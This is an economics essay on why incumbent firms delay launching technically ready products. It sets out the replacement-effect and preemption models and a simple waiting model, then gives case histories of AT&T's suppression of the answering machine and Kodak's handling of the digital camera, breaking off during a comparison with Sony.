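# How incumbent business models delay deployment of technically ready capabilities

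## Why a firm might hold back a product that works

New technology often reaches the public later than its makers could have supplied it. Much of the delay is ordinary, because factories take time to build, prices have to fall, and buyers have to learn that the product exists. But some of it may come from the maker's existing business. An incumbent, a firm that already earns substantial profit from a product the new technology could replace, can sometimes do better by keeping the replacement off the market. This avoids cannibalization, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its old one. The usual example is Kodak, which made its money from film and had an early digital camera. People have suspected similar delays with the answering machine, internet telephone calls, some drug company acquisitions, and the chatbots that Google built before ChatGPT. Anyone forecasting the economic effects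 of AI has to account for this delay, because a capability that stays inside a company changes little outside it.

Two quantities are in dispute in each such story: how long the delay lasted, and how much of it the old business caused.

### Four dates

In an invented example, engineers get a device working on a laboratory bench in 1990, the date of the working prototype. By 1996 the device is technically ready, meaning it works well enough and is cheap enough that some buyers would pay for it. The company makes its first sale to an outside customer in 2001, and the device is in wide use by 2010. The deployment gap, the time between technical readiness and wide use, is 14 years. Counting from the prototype would give 20 years.

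*Innovation Matters* (2020), a book on antitrust policy for high-technology industries, makes a related distinction between invention, the discovery of a new product or process, and innovation, which also requires that someone use the discovery or offer it to others. The date of technical readiness, which matters most here, falls between the two. Before 1996 nobody would have bought the device at a price that covered its cost, so the company gave up no sales by keeping it in the laboratory. Its business model can therefore be blamed only for the delay after 1996.

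This rule probably undercounts delay. A firm can also protect an old product by underfunding the research that would make the new one ready, which delays the readiness date itself. But to measure this delay, a historian has to guess when a better-funded laboratory would have finished, and such guesses are hard to check.

A technically ready product may launch late for several reasons. The price may suit only a few enthusiasts. The product may need complements that do not exist yet, as an electric car needs chargers. A regulator may have to approve it. Demand may be weak because people are used to what they have. Such obstacles can last a long time. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2025), in *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise*, point out that decades separated early digital photography technology from a mass market for the cameras. Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*,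 sorts the economic influences on an incumbent's timing into cannibalization, differences in the cost of innovating, the wish to get in ahead of rivals, and institutions such as patent and trade rules. A late launch alone does not show whether cannibalization or another of these influences caused the delay.

### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the basic argument in 1962. A firm's incentive to invent is the profit it would earn with an invention minus the profit it would earn without it. A monopolist already earns a profit without the invention, which reduces its incentive.

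Suppose that buyers take 100 − P units a year at price P, and that each unit costs 80 to make. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 90. It sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100 a year. If a new process cuts the unit cost to 40, the most profitable price falls to 70. The monopolist then sells 30 units at a margin of 30 and earns 900 a year, 800 more than before the invention.

A firm in a competitive industry, where price has already fallen to cost and nobody earns a profit, gains more from a patent on the same process. It can also charge 70, since its rivals cannot go below 80, and it also earns 900. All 900 is a gain because the firm earned nothing before, while the monopolist gains only 800 because it already earned 100. If developing the process costs the equivalent of 850 a year, the competitive firm will pay for it and the monopolist will not.

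In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the theory, Gilbert (2006) calls an invention of this size drastic. The inventor's most profitable price is below the old cost of production, so competition from the old technology does not limit what it charges. Arrow's ranking also holds for smaller improvements. If the cost falls only to 70, the monopolist charges 85 and earns 225, which is 125 more than before. An inventor in a competitive market cannot charge more than 80, because rivals would undercut it, but it sells 20 units at a margin of 10 and gains 200.

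Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks it is common sense that a firm earning substantial profits has an interest in the status quo and is less likely to upset it. He notes that Jean Tirole named this the replacement effect.

Arrow, however, was writing about cheaper ways to make the same good, and his result is weaker for new goods, which are the subject of most of the famous stories of delay. A monopolist with both an old and a new product can sell each to different customers at different prices, which a newcomer with only the new product cannot do. Gilbert reports a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which this advantage makes the new product worth more to the monopolist than to a new competitor, even though every consumer prefers the new product to the old one. Similarly, in the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist selling both products has the stronger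 incentive to introduce the new one when it is the better of the two. According to Gilbert, the replacement effect holds most clearly when competition in the old product is intense for everyone but the monopolist and when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

### Preemption, and Reinganum's reply

Arrow assumed that no rival could enter the monopolist's market with either the old technology or the new one. In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption and reached the opposite conclusion for many inventions.

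In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more on research wins it for certain. If the newcomer wins the patent on the smaller improvement, which cuts the cost from 80 to 70, it charges just under 80 and takes the whole market, and the monopolist's profit drops from 100 to nothing. The monopolist therefore earns 225 if it wins and nothing if it loses, while the newcomer earns 200 or nothing, so the monopolist can outbid it. The threat of entry raises the invention's value to the monopolist from 125 a year to 225.

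Preemption means moving early to stop a rival from moving first. It works because one seller can earn more from a market than two competing sellers can together, 225 against 200 in this example. A drastic invention removes this advantage, because either firm would earn 900 from the cheaper process and so would bid the same amount for it.

Gilbert acknowledges that the result holds only if the higher spender wins with near certainty, the patent blocks every other way into the market, and the monopolist has no competitors in the old technology. John Vickers found that when many similar firms share the old market and the improvement is small, a newcomer has more reason to bid than any of them. The result also doesn't establish that the winner will sell the product. A monopolist that wins the patent has locked out its rivals, so it can leave the patent unused if the old product earns more than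 the new one would.

Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 reply changed only the assumption that winning is certain. In her model, spending more raises a firm's chance of making the discovery but never guarantees it. The probability that a firm succeeds before date t is 1 − e^(−ht), where h, the hazard rate, is its chance of success per unit of time given that it has not yet succeeded.

That brings the replacement effect back. With the drastic invention, either firm would earn 900 by finishing first, but until one of them does, the monopolist collects its 100 a year and the challenger collects nothing. Research that hastens the monopolist's discovery also hastens the end of that income, so the monopolist spends less than the challenger and is more likely to lose. In 1985 Reinganum extended the model to many challengers and a series of drastic inventions, and the current leader still spent less than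 those trying to displace it.

Her result does not cover every case either. When the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, Gilbert easily constructs numerical examples in which the incumbent spends more than twice as much as the newcomer. Her model also assumes that past research gives no head start. In other models that Gilbert surveys, experience accumulates and discovery is certain once experience reaches some threshold. A firm that is far enough ahead can then proceed at whatever pace it likes, because its rivals give up.

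The disagreement is therefore about how likely a rival is to arrive, how soon, and how much damage it would do. All three arguments are about research spending, but a delay in deployment begins after the research is finished. The same opposing forces affect the decision to launch, and one inequality can express how they do so.

### A model of waiting

An incumbent has a new product that it could launch today. While it waits, it earns F a year from the old product. If it launches first, it earns N a year permanently. If a rival launches first, the incumbent earns L a year permanently, including any earnings from launching its own product later. The chance that a rival launches in any given year is h, and the firm discounts future money at rate r. Suppose that F is larger than N and N is larger than L, so the firm prefers its present position to launching, but would rather launch first than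 follow a rival.

A yearly payment that continues forever is worth the payment divided by r, so launching now is worth N/r. If the firm waits one year, it collects F. At the end of that year it faces a chance h that a rival has launched, which leaves it with L/r, and a chance 1 − h that none has, in which case it can launch and have N/r. Waiting is therefore worth

(F + h × L/r + (1 − h) × N/r) / (1 + r).

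Set this above N/r, multiply both sides by 1 + r, and cancel the N/r that then appears on each side. What remains is

F − N > h(N − L)/r.

The left side is the extra profit from selling the old product for one more year, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting that year, which is the chance of losing the lead multiplied by the value of having it.

With F = 100, N = 70, L = 20 and r = 0.1, the left side is 30 and the right side is 500h, so waiting is more profitable only while h is below 6 percent a year. At a steady 6 percent, the average time until a rival launches is almost 17 years. A firm with these numbers should therefore hold its product back only if it expects a rival to take longer than that to launch.

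Other numbers move the threshold a long way.

| Situation | F | N | L | r | Waiting pays while h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Incumbent can catch up easily | 100 | 70 | 50 | 0.1 | 15% |
| New product earns nearly as much as the old | 100 | 90 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Old product already in decline | 80 | 70 | 20 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Managers discount the future heavily | 100 | 70 | 20 | 0.2 | 12% |

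The largest jump comes from L. A firm whose customers will stay for a while, out of habit or because switching is a nuisance, loses little by moving second and can tolerate a serious threat. Shapiro argues more generally that where brand loyalty or switching costs hold customers in place, few sales are open to contest and the incentive to innovate is weak. An impatient firm also has more reason to wait, since it earns the old profit now and the damage from a rival comes later.

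Other theoretical models predict similar delays. *Strategies for product cannibalism* (Conner, 1988) describes a market leader that develops its next product, then shelves it until a rival successfully challenges the current bestseller. Such a leader may spend more on research than its challengers, so a large research budget is poor evidence that a firm intends to deploy what it finds. In Wang and Hui's three-period model, presented in *Delayed Product Introduction*, a monopolist with no rival may postpone an improved version although the technology for it is already available.

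Some evidence suggests that real firms behave this way. According to *Competition, Cannibalization, and New Product Introductions*, a study of the pharmaceutical industry, drug companies often delay a new launch until the threat of generic copies has reduced the sales that the launch would take from their existing drugs. In the model's terms, the generics push F down toward N. The firm launches because it has less left to protect, whether or not anyone else has a competing new drug.

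Some of the model's simplifications matter. It holds F, N, L and h constant, so the firm either launches at once or waits until a rival moves. In practice, delays usually end when the old product declines or a rival's demonstration suggests that a launch is near. The model also assumes that launching costs nothing and permanently ends the threat from rivals. If a rival could still enter afterward, launching would be worth less than N/r and the case for waiting would be stronger. By contrast, Nault and Vandenbosch (1996), in *Eating Your Own Lunch*, found that an incumbent under threat will launch first even at a loss, unless the newcomer has lower launch costs.

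The fixed h also assumes that rivals do not act strategically. *Disruptive Timing* analyzes an entrant that chooses its timing, sometimes rushing and sometimes holding off, in ways that make it harder for the incumbent to justify a response. The incumbent in the model knows the relevant figures and maximizes the whole firm's profit. In a real company, the head of the old division may have a bonus to protect and the power to veto a launch. Or, as in Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, managers may neglect a product because their best customers do not want it yet. Such a firm may hold back a product even when the inequality favors a launch.

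### What an incumbent can do

The simplest way for a firm to delay deployment is to withhold a product it already has. Withholding alone delays public access only if nobody else can supply the product. In that situation, h is also low and withholding is profitable.

An incumbent can instead reshape the new product so that it takes fewer sales from the old one, for example by leaving out a feature, setting a high price, or selling it only together with the old product. *Market Segmentation, Cannibalization, and the Timing of Product Introductions* models a seller with two groups of customers, one of which values quality more. A cheap model released alongside the expensive one would take some of its buyers. The seller can make the cheap model worse, or make it better and release it later. Reshaping the new product raises N, which brings the launch forward. In the starting case, raising N from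 70 to 85 cuts the threshold from 6 percent to 2.3 percent. The date of first sale then makes deployment look early, although buyers may wait years longer for what the technology could already do.

The firm's remaining options target its rivals. For example, it can buy a competing project and close it. Suppose that h, the yearly chance that a rival appears, is 10 percent. The firm in the starting case should then launch, which is worth 700. Waiting until a rival appears is worth (F + hL/r)/(r + h), which would be about 867 if purchases could cut h to 2 percent. The firm would pay up to 167 for that reduction, more than a year and a half of its old profit, and would then no longer plan to launch.

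Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the patent race, and no preemptive patenting occurs. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but Salant saw no more reason to expect the incumbent to buy out the newcomer than the reverse. Shapiro observes that large firms often speed the spread of a start-up's invention by acquiring it, so a purchase doesn't always end in a closure. *Innovation Matters* describes the big technology platforms as good at buying potential competitors before the deals are large enough to trigger antitrust review, but it also says that the prospect of such a sale is sometimes the strongest reason to start a project. A firm that buys a rival and closes it may therefore encourage others to start.

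Finally, an incumbent can refuse access if it is a gatekeeper, meaning that rivals need its network, platform or permission to reach users. A rival with a finished product and willing customers may then be unable to serve them. Refusal can lower h, and when it only slows a rival down, it can raise L. It also carries legal risk because, as Shapiro notes, this kind of resistance can amount to exclusion that violates antitrust law.

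### The comparison firm

F, N, L and h are seldom public, and executives rarely write down that they are protecting an old product. A more practical test is to compare the incumbent with a firm that could build the same product but has no old product to protect. Cost, missing complements, regulation and weak demand hold back both firms, while cannibalization holds back only the incumbent.

In the invented example, the device was ready in 1996 and the incumbent first sold it in 2001. If a comparison firm began selling in 1999, the first three years of the delay had other causes, and the old business can account for the last two. If the comparison firm also waited until 2001, the old business explains little of the delay. Igami's study of hard disk drives similarly compares when established makers and newcomers adopted each new disk size.

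The two-year difference may be too high or too low. It is too high if the incumbent was also slower for reasons unrelated to its old profits, such as layers of management or a reputation that a faulty product could damage. It is also too high if the comparison firm launched a product that barely worked, or was chosen because it was the earliest of a dozen entrants. It is too low if the incumbent had blocked the comparison firm or bought its most promising competitors, because then the benchmark is also late. The test measures the incumbent's delay, which can differ from the public's, since buyers who could get the device elsewhere from 1999 did not have to wait for the incumbent.

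Comparison is hardest when a firm has a complete monopoly, because the law may have kept every comparable firm out of the market. The closest comparisons are sellers of the same device in other countries, or outside manufacturers that found some customers the monopolist could not stop them from serving.

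## The Bell telephone monopoly and the answering machine, 1934 to the 1980s

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone network. It controlled the long-distance lines, the local companies that served most customers, the factories that made their equipment, and a research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories. Together these made up the Bell System. At the end of 1953, Bell companies operated more than 41 million of the country's 50 million telephones, according to the annual report of the federal telephone regulator, the FCC (*Report of the Federal Communications Commission*, 1954).

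AT&T delayed the adoption of the answering machine, but probably for much less time than popular accounts suggest. Its engineers had a working machine in 1934, and most American households did not own one until the 1990s. Popular accounts, which often cite the machine as a product AT&T suppressed, blame the company for nearly all of that time.

### Hickman's machine

Magnetic recording is older than Bell Labs. In 1898 the Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen patented the telegraphone, which stored sound as a magnetic pattern on steel wire. Invention & Technology's *The Answering Machine* (2000) describes the telegraphone as a machine that jammed and often produced incomprehensible recordings. The American company that sold it went bankrupt in 1915 after selling a few hundred. Part of the trouble was that the wire had to move past the recording head at six feet a second or more to capture high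 frequencies.

Bell Labs gave Clarence Hickman a telegraphone as his first assignment. In a 1978 letter to his great-niece (in Brady, 1999, *Clarence Hickman #2*), he recalled immediately suggesting that thin steel tape replace the wire, with the magnetic poles directly opposite each other on either side of the tape. Wire twists as it runs, which forces the poles apart and smears the recording. Because tape lies flat, the poles can sit close together and magnetize a very short stretch at a time. *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (Hickman, 1937) reported a good response to high frequencies at 16 inches a second and adequate speech at 8. A nine-inch coil held half an hour of sound at the faster speed, and the user could erase and reuse it.

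By 1934 Hickman had built an answering machine about six feet tall. When nobody picked up the telephone, it beeped and recorded the caller's message. Bell Labs tried it on its own callers for six months that year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

AT&T then ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic storage. According to the legal scholar Tim Wu's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, the machine remained unknown until the historian Mark Clark came across Hickman's notebook in the company archive. Clark also found the memoranda in which management explained the order. He published his findings in 1993, concluding that AT&T had refused to develop magnetic recording for consumers and had discouraged others from doing so.

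### Management's reasons

Executives worried that recorders would discourage people from making telephone calls. One wrote in 1930, four years before the trial, that if people thought a recorder might be connected at either end of the line, it "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone." Businessmen might fear that a recorded conversation could undo a written contract. Other callers might avoid obscene or ethically doubtful subjects.

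This is an unusual form of cannibalization, because nobody would have bought an answering machine instead of a telephone. But AT&T had the same incentive to wait. The Bell System took in $1.17 billion in 1940, so a 1 percent fall in revenue would have cost it nearly $12 million a year. AT&T would have had to sell more than 23,000 answering machines a year to bring in as much, at $500 each, roughly what such machines cost in the 1960s. Even a slight risk that people would make fewer calls could therefore outweigh any income that managers expected from the machines.

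The fear proved groundless, and there were reasons to doubt it at the time. An answering machine completes calls that would otherwise go unanswered, and by 1947 federal regulators had settled on another remedy for the privacy problem, a tone that warned callers they were being recorded. But AT&T's managers seem to have sincerely expected to lose business, and a firm acts on the profits it expects. *Smithsonian* also repeats a claim that AT&T stood to lose up to a third of its business. That figure came from the American Telegraphone Company, which had failed to sell Poulsen's recorder, so it is poor evidence of what AT&T believed.

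AT&T also had a smaller interest to protect. In 1936 it began letting customers forward their calls to a distant switchboard, where an operator wrote down messages. The History of Sound Recording's *AT&T's Response* explains that AT&T leased the switchboards to private answering services. An automatic machine would have competed with these services, although the loss of calls is a much larger concern in Clark's documents.

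Clark also described a motive that had less to do with revenue. He wrote that management believed it could guarantee good service only by controlling every part of the network and everything attached to it (quoted in History of Computer Communications, *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*). An engineer could sincerely believe this, but it also justified keeping competitors out.

### The ban on outside equipment

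The order to Bell Labs could keep only Bell's own machine off the market. To stop other manufacturers, AT&T relied on its tariffs, the terms of service that telephone companies file with regulators. Since 1911 these had prohibited customers from attaching any equipment that the telephone company did not supply. By 1951 the California version covered attachment "whether physically, by induction or otherwise" and allowed the company to cut off customers who disobeyed. AT&T applied the rule even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth.

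The ban made AT&T a gatekeeper, a position that telephone companies later used against internet calls. In the waiting model, the ban kept h, the yearly chance that a rival would launch, close to zero, so waiting was more profitable than launching even if the old business earned only slightly more than the new one would.

*Doehart Corporation vs. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1951), a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission, shows how the ban worked in practice. Doehart distributed the Tele-Magnet, an answering machine made by Mohawk Business Machines of New York, and sold 38 in California in about a year. During that time the local Bell company warned users and prospective buyers that the machine broke the rules, and threatened to disconnect them. Doehart asked the commission to suspend the ban.

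The Tele-Magnet answered calls without being wired to the telephone. A coil sensed the ring, a mechanical arm lifted the receiver, and a loudspeaker played a greeting into the mouthpiece. Doehart's president testified that the one in his office had taken four or five thousand messages, and three other users called theirs reliable. John Parrott, an AT&T engineer who had tested several, disagreed. In his tests, many calls from other telephone exchanges were unintelligible, room noise could drown out the caller, and the recording wire broke several times. One of the first four machines he received did not work at all. At the hearing, the demonstration machine failed to rewind properly, but two others correctly recorded messages that the officials telephoned in.

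The commission found the device "not practicable" and dismissed the complaint without deciding whether the ban was reasonable. Its finding somewhat weakens the argument that AT&T suppressed the technology, because an unreliable machine would have sold poorly under any rules. But Parrott blamed many of the faults on the heavy amplification the design required. A direct electrical connection would probably have needed less amplification, but no independent manufacturer could expect AT&T to permit one.

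Mohawk and another manufacturer, Jordaphone, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1949. In 1954 the FCC concluded that people would use answering machines mainly for local and in-state calls, and it left the matter to state and local authorities. A manufacturer that wanted a national market therefore had to win permission state by state.

### From the Hush-A-Phone to registered equipment

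AT&T's first important defeat concerned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. In December 1948 its manufacturer complained to the FCC that AT&T was telling dealers and customers not to use it. The FCC took seven years to dismiss the complaint, including four years after the last oral argument. It accepted that the cup did not physically harm the network but objected that the cup muffled the speaker's voice for the person at the other end.

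A federal appeals court reversed the decision in November 1956. Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, noted that a customer could muffle a call just as well with a cupped hand. He held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to stop banning devices that did no damage, which on its face protected any harmless answering machine. But AT&T's revised tariff still prohibited equipment that connected the telephone to other systems, and the FCC let it take effect. For years afterward, the agency cited that prohibition when people asked about attachments. Regulators therefore share responsibility for this part of the delay.

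The ban ended eleven years later in a case about the Carterfone, a device that linked telephones to mobile radios. Thomas Carter had sold about 3,500 of them by 1966, and his antitrust suit against AT&T led to an FCC hearing. The FCC struck down the tariff in June 1968. Its decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968), held that the tariff had been unlawful since its inception because it prohibited harmless devices along with harmful ones. The FCC also allowed telephone companies to set reasonable technical standards for outside equipment.

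AT&T responded by requiring a coupler, a protective device installed between the customer's equipment and the line. *Invention & Technology* calls the couplers expensive and suggests that they protected Bell's own products as well as its wires. Customers could avoid the coupler by buying a machine that held the telephone handset in a cradle, but the sound was poor.

The technical argument for couplers had some merit. In 1974 PhoneMate challenged the coupler requirement for an answering machine powered by four batteries, which seemed too weak to cause harm. The machine turned out to have a design flaw that could cause harm in some circumstances, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. AT&T and PhoneMate settled by putting protective circuitry inside every machine, which also showed that a separate coupler was unnecessary.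 Regulators disagreed about the broader evidence. State regulators reviewed 1,523 problem cases in 1973 and concluded that customers' own equipment had reduced service quality. Five weeks later the FCC reported that it had found no statistically meaningful difference in the same data between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'.

In October 1975 the FCC decided that equipment meeting its technical specifications could connect directly, without a coupler. State regulators and other opponents fought the registration program in court until 1977, when an appeals court upheld it and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Some local restrictions survived, and Morton writes in *Answering Machines* that most local companies stopped enforcing them only after the breakup of AT&T in 1984.

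### How long AT&T delayed the product

Wu's figure of sixty years measures how long the records lay in the archive, from Hickman's demonstration in the 1930s to Clark's discovery in the 1990s. The work was only partly secret during that time. Bell Labs' magazine printed an article by Hickman on recorded speech in 1933. He received a patent on his recording method in January 1934 and described his tape system at length in a 1937 article. His patent *Magnetic telegraphone* (1939) covers a related machine that recorded on discs. Its application was filed in August 1936, which suggests that some magnetic research continued after the order to stop. The answering machine and management's reasons for abandoning it stayed hidden, and the 1937 article describes the recorder without mentioning that it had answered a telephone.

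Magnetic recording also continued to develop outside Bell. Fritz Pfleumer patented a magnetic tape in Germany in 1928 and licensed it to the electrical company AEG. The Computer History Museum's *1935* dates the Berlin debut of AEG's commercial tape recorder, the Magnetophon, to that year. Hickman cited two German articles about it. AT&T's decision may well have slowed tape recording in the United States, where the technology later arrived mainly through German imports, but engineers elsewhere could develop it without Bell's permission.

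The answering machine's delay as a product should be counted from 1936, when a Swiss company introduced the Ipsophon, which recorded on steel tape. According to The History of Sound Recording's *The Scene in Europe*, it was a commercial success with large offices but much too expensive for homes. The technology was therefore ready by then, at least for large organizations.

According to Morton, Bell companies first leased answering machines in 1950. A year later AT&T introduced the Peatrophone, which used two phonograph turntables in a metal box the size of a milk crate. American offices had waited about 14 years for something that European offices could already buy. The monopoly explains most of that wait, because AT&T withheld its own machine and blocked other companies' machines, although the Second World War would have interrupted sales for several of those years anyway.

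After 1950, price mattered more. In 1962 the New York company Robosonics introduced a rugged and reliable machine, but The History of Sound Recording's *Answering Machines of the 1960s* reports that most models cost over $500. The best machines cost $800 to $900 in the early 1970s. Buyers were mostly small businesses that could not afford a receptionist and people who liked expensive gadgets. The average price then fell below $100, an even larger drop after adjusting for two decades of inflation, and sales quadrupled between 1982 and 1986. Morton puts sales above a million a year in the early 1980s and says it took until the mid-1990s for most households to own a machine.

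This growth cannot be credited to falling prices alone, because the last restrictions disappeared during the same years. A country with cheap machines and a strict ban, or expensive machines and no ban, would help separate the two causes, but the available comparisons are less clear. The independent American telephone companies served some nine million telephones, but their trade association sided with AT&T in both the Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone cases. Other countries often had telephone monopolies too. In Germany, for example, a 1930s answering machine called the Tefifon failed to meet the requirements of the postal and telegraph administration, according to Elektor. In Australia, *Telephone Answering Machines* traces the first practical models for subscribers to a 1959 paper, nine years after Bell companies began leasing theirs.

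Morton's account contains the best evidence for a longer American delay. He writes that Europeans used answering machines widely while AT&T was banning them, but he gives no sales figures, and the Ipsophon's customers were organizations. The machines may have been widely used in European offices but almost absent from European homes, as their prices would suggest.

AT&T's share of the delay therefore depends on the buyer. Large offices were delayed by up to 14 years, mostly because of AT&T. For households, almost sixty years passed between technical readiness in 1936 and majority ownership in the mid-1990s, and AT&T's share is much smaller. The ban and the couplers raised costs and discouraged manufacturers whose competition might have lowered prices sooner. A reasonable guess is that this delayed household adoption by a few years, and by ten at most, which is about a sixth of the gap. The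 ten-year figure assumes that open competition from 1950 would have made the machines affordable a decade earlier, which is doubtful because households would still have had to wait for cheap electronics.

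## Kodak and the digital camera, 1975 to 2012

People tell much the same story about the Eastman Kodak Company as about AT&T, although Kodak could not block other companies' cameras the way AT&T could keep other companies' answering machines off its lines. In 1975 Steve Sasson, a young Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera. In the usual telling, managers suppressed it because it used no film and Kodak made its money from film. Digital photography arrived anyway, and Kodak went bankrupt in January 2012. In the version in *5 fun facts about digital cameras*, from the V&A museum in London, Sasson was under strict orders to keep the technology secret.

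If there was such an order, it didn't last long. Kodak applied for a patent on the camera in 1977 and received it in December 1978, after which anyone could read how the camera worked. The fact-checking site Snopes rates the story a "Mixture." The archival history by Vinokurova and Kapoor departs much further from the story. It describes a company that invested in digital photography for four decades, sold many digital products, and still failed. Why Kodak failed is a separate question from whether it delayed the digital camera, because a company can go bankrupt without having delayed a product.

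### The 1975 prototype

Sasson's camera was about the size of a toaster. Its lens came from a bin of used movie-camera parts, and its sensor was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a chip that turns light into an electrical signal. The camera captured a 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white picture in a twentieth of a second, then took 23 seconds to record it on a cassette tape. The user needed a separate playback unit and a television to see the picture.

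Sasson demonstrated the camera to managers during 1976, and they kept asking when consumers might be able to use one. In an interview for PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, he recalled asking Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would match 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him 1 million, or 2 million for color, while his camera had 10,000. He estimated that consumers would have to wait 15 to 20 years. Going from 10,000 to 2 million pixels takes between seven and eight doublings, or about 15 years if the number doubles every two years, roughly as Moore's law predicts for the transistors on a chip.

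Managers decided not to sell the camera. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, the managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, and they objected to the low resolution and high cost. An earlier draft of their article, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2022), also attributes the decision to fears of cannibalization. The published article drops that explanation, though it accepts that such fears probably affected some of Kodak's decisions. Sasson told PetaPixel that a camera that needed no film or paper was an unpopular proposal at a company that sold both, but he also thinks managers were right to complain about the picture quality.

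Kodak's prototype digital camera worked, but it had only one two-hundredth of the pixels it needed and was nowhere near technically ready. That matters more than Kodak's motives for leaving it in the laboratory in 1976, because people would not have paid for it. Kodak could still have caused a delay later by underfunding the research or by refusing to sell better cameras once it had them.

### Cheap cameras and profitable film

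Kodak had a large film business to protect. Its founder, George Eastman, sold cameras cheaply so that people would buy film. The first Kodak camera cost $25 in 1888, and by 1900 the company sold one for $1. Eastman estimated that every camera would use at least twenty rolls. Kodak went on to make nine of every ten rolls of film Americans bought, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lowballing of Kodak's Patent Portfolio*.

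These profits lasted because film was hard to make. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital division from 1997 to 2003, describes the process in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Color film had as many as 24 layers of chemicals, which Kodak applied in the dark to plastic moving at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. Digital cameras lacked this protection because a good engineer could buy the components and put one together.

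In the waiting model, Kodak's yearly profit from film (F) was therefore large, and the profit it could expect after launching digital cameras (N) was small, which favors delay. But the chance that a rival would launch (h) was also high, because any electronics company could enter the market.

Customers must also be willing to switch before a new product can take sales from an old one. In the early 1980s, 80 percent of the film cameras in use cost less than $50, and an electronic camera would have needed more than 2 million pixels to match their pictures. The electronic cameras that reached the market later in the decade had fewer than 400,000 pixels and cost thousands of dollars, so Kodak could have sold every one of them without losing much film business.

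### What Kodak sold and what it held back

Kodak funded digital imaging research in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972 it assigned 22 researchers to develop electronic image sensors, and in 1979 they produced their first working device. By 1978 the company had correctly forecast that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. From the early 1980s it spent about a third of its research budget on digital technologies. In 1986 it built the first CCD sensor with more than a million pixels. A consultant said at the time that this surprised the industry, which had expected such advances to come from Japan.

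By November 1986 a Kodak subsidiary called Videk was taking orders for the Megaplus, a black-and-white camera that used the new sensor. It was stationary, built for laboratories and factories, with a 15-pound power supply and a price of $11,500 to $18,000. In 1987 a US government customer asked for a camera built around the same sensor. McGarvey recalls in *The Electro-Optic Camera* leading the engineering with a very small team.

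In May 1991 Kodak began selling the Professional Digital Camera System, or DCS, a digital camera for professional photographers that put Kodak's electronics into the body of a Nikon film camera. It cost $20,000 to $25,000 and, according to IEEE Spectrum, needed a storage unit that weighed 5 kilograms. Kodak had sold 974 by 1994. Even at the top price, those sales would total about $24 million over four years. In 1992 a Wall Street analyst put Kodak's operating losses on electronic photography at $200 million to $400 million a year.

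Kodak's first digital camera for ordinary consumers was sold under Apple's name. Apple approached Kodak in the early 1990s and asked it to build a camera for the Macintosh (Elmer-DeWitt, 2012, *Bankrupt Kodak loses a key Apple patent ruling*). The resulting QuickTake 100 went on sale in 1994 for $749. In their published article, Vinokurova and Kapoor report first-year sales of 80,000, an eightfold increase on all the digital cameras sold until then. Their draft gives 40,000 and adds that the sales disappointed Apple. Either figure shows that some consumers were now willing to pay for a digital camera, so 1994 is a reasonable date for technical readiness in the consumer market.

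The mass market took several more years to develop. Worldwide sales of digital cameras first passed a million a year in 1999 and overtook sales of film cameras in 2002. Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003, but the company led the American market in 2004 and 2005.

Kodak held back at least two cameras. One was a still-video camera similar to models that Canon and Sony were selling. Kodak developed it alongside the electronic photography equipment it introduced in 1987 but never marketed it. The prototype's price was about $3,000, similar to its rivals' prices, and Vinokurova and Kapoor don't say why Kodak held it back.

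The evidence that Kodak held back a digital camera to protect film sales is much better for the one Sasson and his colleague Robert Hills built in 1989 than for the 1975 prototype. The 1989 camera had 1.2 million pixels, compressed its images, and stored them on memory cards. Business Insider's *This man invented the digital camera in 1975*, which draws on an interview Sasson gave to The New York Times, reports that Kodak's marketing department told him it could sell the camera but wouldn't, because of the threat to film sales. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* also connects the refusal to the 1989 camera, but Snopes quotes the same remark while discussing the 1975 prototype, where it would support the familiar story much better. By 1991, Kodak was selling a digital camera, the DCS.

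### Sony and Canon

Sony makes a good comparison because it had no film business to protect and approached electronic photography as an extension of its video camera business. In August 1981 it demonstrated the Mavica, which stored up to 50 pictures on a small floppy disk. The Mavica recorded still frames of analog video, so it was not strictly a digital camera. Sony expected to charge about $660.

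After the prototype, Sony needed six more years to bring the Mavica to market. The prototype's picture was slightly worse than a conventional television's, the camera cost too much, and manufacturers were still trying to agree on a standard disk. When the Mavica reached the United States in 1987, it cost $4,000. By then the intended customers were newspapers, whose photographers could send pictures over a telephone line without developing film.

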